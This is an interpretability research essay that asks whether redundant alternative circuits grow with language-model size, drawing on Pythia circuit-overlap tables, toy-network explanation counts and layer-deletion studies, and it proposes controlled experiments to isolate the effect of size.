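Nobody seems to have measured how many alternative circuits a weight-sparse model has, or how much they overlap. The most direct test would be to run the overlap-penalised search from Chen and colleagues on a sparse and a dense model with the same loss. If only the dense model yielded many accurate circuits with little overlap, that would be good evidence that these circuits depend on its extra connections. The test should also include a nonsense task, to show how many circuits the search can assemble when the model has no mechanism for the task.

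## Does redundancy grow with model size?

If alternative circuits depend on a dense model's extra connections, larger models should have more of them. This could mean any of three things:

- Larger models have more possible sets of edges.
- Larger models have more sets of edges that are faithful for a given task.
- Larger models lose less performance when researchers remove part of them.

Each extra edge in a model doubles the number of possible sets of edges, but it does not follow that the number of valid circuits also grows. Chen and colleagues argue that it does grow, combinatorially with a model's depth and width, but they test no model with more than 160 million parameters.

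The number of faithful sets can increase enormously without any increase in the number of mechanisms. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the right answer's score, or 100 components each add 0.1. If a circuit has to keep 80% of the score, it needs eight of the ten components, or 80 of the 100. There are 45 minimal circuits in the first case and about 5 × 10²⁰ in the second. Yet the mechanism is the same sum in both cases, and two random circuits have an IoU of about two thirds. Overlap is therefore a better measure than the number of circuits.

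### Counting explanations in toy networks

Méloux and colleagues varied the size of their logic-gate networks, which have two hidden layers of k neurons each. Raising k from 2 to 5 increases the number of connections from 10 to 40, so the number of possible sets of connections grows about a billionfold. When they found circuits first and then interpreted them, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that carry each algorithm's intermediate values, the median grew from 8 to 3,700.

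This is good evidence that larger toy networks have more explanations, but it doesn't show how fast the number of circuits grew, because each circuit can have many interpretations. One count can even rise while the other falls. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, the average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, while the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

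Language models also learn more as they get larger. The toy networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute several gates at once, so a larger language model may have no more capacity to spare for any one task than a smaller one.

### Five sizes of Pythia

The best figures for language models come from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compares copying circuits in five Pythia models. In the table, "overlap" is the average IoU between circuits found by repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band. The chance figures are for random sets with the same share of edges. The last column shows how much of the full circuit's accuracy remains when only the strict core is kept, which is the set of edges found in all five word conditions.

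| Model | Layers × heads | Edges in the model | Share kept | Overlap | Chance overlap | Accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 79.5% | 18.3% | 71% |
| 160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 58.9% | 6.6% | 67% |
| 410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 44.6% | 2.2% | 53% |
| 1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 47.8% | 4.8% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 38.5% | 1.4% | 14% |

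Repeated searches agree less in the larger models, with a slight reversal at 1B. But the number of edges also differs between models, and it doesn't always rise with the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only an eighth as many edges. The number of edges depends on how many layers and heads a model has, not on their size, and tripling the number of heads gives roughly nine times as many edges. Pythia-410M has 384 heads of dimension 64, while Pythia-1B has 128 heads of dimension 256.

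The number of edges also depends on how researchers count them. Makou and colleagues count a head's query, key and value inputs together, which gives Pythia-160M 11,467 edges. The figures from Chen and colleagues imply about 32,500 edges for the same model.

Two pairs of models allow a fairer comparison. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs, and the overlap is six percentage points lower in the larger model. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have graphs of similar size, and the overlap is 11 points lower in the larger one. The overlap expected by chance differs by less than two points in each pair.

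This suggests that model size matters even when the graph stays the same. However, Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and in both pairs the larger model's threshold was about 2.5 times as high. The larger models' circuits also matched the full model's output less closely, with a KL divergence of about 0.5 instead of 0.3. Changing the threshold this much typically makes a circuit two or three times larger or smaller, so the threshold could explain why the 1.4B circuits are smaller than the 410M ones, and it might explain some of the lower overlap.

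Makou and colleagues take the strict core's declining performance in larger models as a sign that these models have more redundant pathways. A less reliable search could also cause the decline. Suppose the answer depends on a path of five edges, and each search includes each edge with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The whole path then appears in all five circuits 60% of the time. If the probability for each edge is 95%, this falls to 28%.

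There is some evidence that searches get less reliable as models grow. Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG, keeping as many edges as ACDC had. The accuracy of the EAP-IG circuits fell from 24% in the smallest model to 2% in the largest, although ACDC had found much more accurate circuits of the same size in every model. The overlap between the two methods' circuits fell from 60% to 28%. Makou and colleagues accept that five models are too few to separate the effects of size, graph shape and how well each model does the task.

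### How large are the models with low-overlap circuits?

Researchers have found low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and weaker evidence of them in Pythia-160M. Both models are tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have run the overlap-penalised search on a larger one.

The Llama 3 experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that models with up to 8 billion parameters have several sufficient sets of attention heads, though not complete circuits. But the deletion experiments by Punzo and colleagues suggest that redundancy does not grow with model size. After they deleted each model's animacy circuit, no model with 3 or 4 billion parameters had a better replacement than GPT-2 small did.

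Differences between model families could easily hide an effect of size. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, but the IOI sheaves in Pythia-160M have more than twice as many edges on average.

### The same algorithm with more parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. Each circuit had to keep at least 80% of the model's performance.

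For IOI, every model with at least 160 million parameters used much the same algorithm, similar to the one in GPT-2 small. The 160M model differed slightly because it had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name.

Copy-suppression heads also helped with IOI in these models by lowering the score of the repeated name. This makes it more plausible that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small solves IOI the same way in the three-edge sheaf.

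Larger models tended to have circuits with more heads and MLPs. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. If the analysis covered the six standard Pythia sizes in this range, only the Greater-Than correlation would be statistically significant, because the threshold would be about 0.81. A larger circuit also isn't a sign of redundancy, since the circuit in the 100-component example needs 80 components only because each one contributes so little.

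Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models were more stable during training, while Makou and colleagues found less overlap between circuits in larger models. The first study compared the components in circuits from different stages of training, and the second compared the edges in circuits from repeated searches of a finished model. Both results could hold if larger models use the same components consistently but allow more ways of connecting them.

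In Pythia-160M, some heads stopped performing their functions during training and others began performing them. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, while the model's performance on IOI stayed fairly steady. Several heads can therefore learn the same function, but since the model's weights changed in between, it may never have had two circuits at once.

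### Do larger models repair themselves better?

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of many sizes, but that doesn't mean it gets stronger with size. It also varies a lot within a single model. In Pythia-410M, they found a late head with a substantial direct effect, but the effect of removing the head had no clear relation to its direct effect. This suggests that the model repaired the loss almost completely on some tokens. For other heads in the same model, the repair was only partial.

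Removing one head is also a smaller change to a larger model. One head is 0.7% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 0.3% of those in Pythia-410M. A fair comparison would have to remove parts that contribute equally to the behaviour in each model.

Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, but those results don't show whether redundancy grows with size either. For each model, they compared the damage from removing the ten heads their method chose with the damage from removing ten random heads. The ratio varied widely, but the models come from six families, so the variation could reflect architecture as well as size. Ten heads are also a larger share of a small model than of a large one. And the ratio measures how well the method picks important heads, not how much the model recovers after losing them.

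### Deleting whole layers

Larger language models can still work well after losing an entire layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting the first layer ruined the predictions.

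A model with more layers can have fewer parameters. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while the largest Pythia model that Lad and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion in 32. A single layer is 8.3% of the depth of GPT-2 small but only 2.1% of the depth of GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues found GPT-2 models more robust than Pythia models, and they suspect this is because GPT-2 models were trained with dropout and have fewer parameters per layer.

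Small models can tolerate much heavier deletion on a narrow task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) repeatedly removed whichever layer of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, mattered least for IOI. About half the layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and GPT-2 small showed the same robustness.

Recent work gives no clear sign that larger models cope better with losing a layer. In *No Free Swap* (2026), GPT-2 Medium kept 96.6% of its average accuracy after losing one carefully chosen layer, and Qwen3-8B kept 91.7%. The two models were tested on different sets of tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The loss also depends on the type of test. Qwen3-8B kept about 96% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests but only 75% on LAMBADA, where it had to produce the exact last word of a passage.

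Which layers seem redundant also depends on how researchers measure the damage from removing them. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares two criteria for choosing which layers to remove. The best candidates form a block in the middle and later layers when the aim is to keep predicting ordinary text well, but they are more spread out when the aim is to keep a task's right answer ahead of the wrong ones. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) adds that similar layers are close together in some model families and spread across the network in others. Researchers who compare a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore mistake a difference in design for an effect of size.

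Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested every possible choice of layer groups to remove, which took about 53,000 pruned models from four families. The best layers to remove were in separate places when nothing replaced them, but formed a single block when they were replaced with a linear map, a matrix that approximates what the missing layers did. The method they developed from this works on models with up to 27 billion parameters. But a model repaired with a linear map contains a new part, so its performance doesn't show that the original model had a spare circuit.

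### Smaller steps instead of spare circuits

Deeper models may tolerate the loss of a layer because each layer does less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps, and use the second half of the network mainly to refine the prediction. If every layer contributes equally to the total change, deleting one removes about 8% of it in a 12-layer model but only about 2% in a 48-layer model. The deeper model is more robust, but all its layers are still part of one computation.

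Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where Qwen-2.5 models switch from building new features to refining existing ones. One of their measures compares the direction of each layer's output with the residual stream. Earlier layers tend to erase what is already in the stream, while later layers tend to reinforce it. For another measure, they read a prediction directly from the residual stream after each layer and found where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum.

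The table shows how many layers remain after the switch, according to their results for base models on a commonsense test.

| Model | Total layers | Remaining layers, by direction | Remaining layers, by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (mathematics version) | 28 | 11 | 7 |
| 7B (mathematics version) | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| 14B | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| 32B | 64 | 20 | 3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of layers before the switch stays roughly stable as models grow, so larger models have more layers that only refine. The direction measure broadly supports this, although the 32B model has no more such layers than the 14B model. The prediction measure doesn't support it, because the share of layers that only refine falls from a quarter in the smallest model to a twentieth in the largest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction-based measures are somewhat unstable.

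Even if larger models can lose more layers, this is weak evidence for alternative circuits. Deleting one of 48 layers tests whether that layer is necessary, not whether a small part of the model is sufficient. Averaging over ordinary text can also obscure the fact that a layer is essential for a few tasks. And two alternative circuits could both run through every layer. The IOI sheaves differ mainly in how they connect components, so removing a layer could damage all of them.

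Layer deletion could provide stronger evidence of redundancy if two different sets of layers each performed the task alone. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so researchers could run all 4,096 subsets on IOI and see how little the working ones overlap. They probably wouldn't find two working sets with no layers in common, because the model depends heavily on its first layer.

### How to isolate the effect of size

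The cleanest test would be to train several models on the same text, with the same number of layers and heads, and vary only their width, meaning how many numbers the residual stream and each component use. The models would have identical graphs, so any difference in overlap couldn't come from the number of possible circuits. A second series of models could vary the number of layers and heads while keeping the number of parameters fixed, to measure the effect of the graph.

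Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B already form such a pair. Researchers could run the overlap-penalised search on both, using only prompts that both models get right. They should adjust the search settings until every circuit recovers the same share of its own model's logit difference, and remove idle edges before comparing circuits. They should also run the same search on randomly initialised copies of both models, to check whether wider networks simply give the search more to fit.

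Lower overlap in the 1.4B model under these conditions would be good evidence that size increases the variety of circuits. If the overlap were the same, the wider model could still have more redundancy inside each component, because an edge between a head and an MLP counts as one edge whether the MLP has 4,000 neurons or 8,000. Detecting that redundancy would require repeating the comparison with individual neurons as the units.
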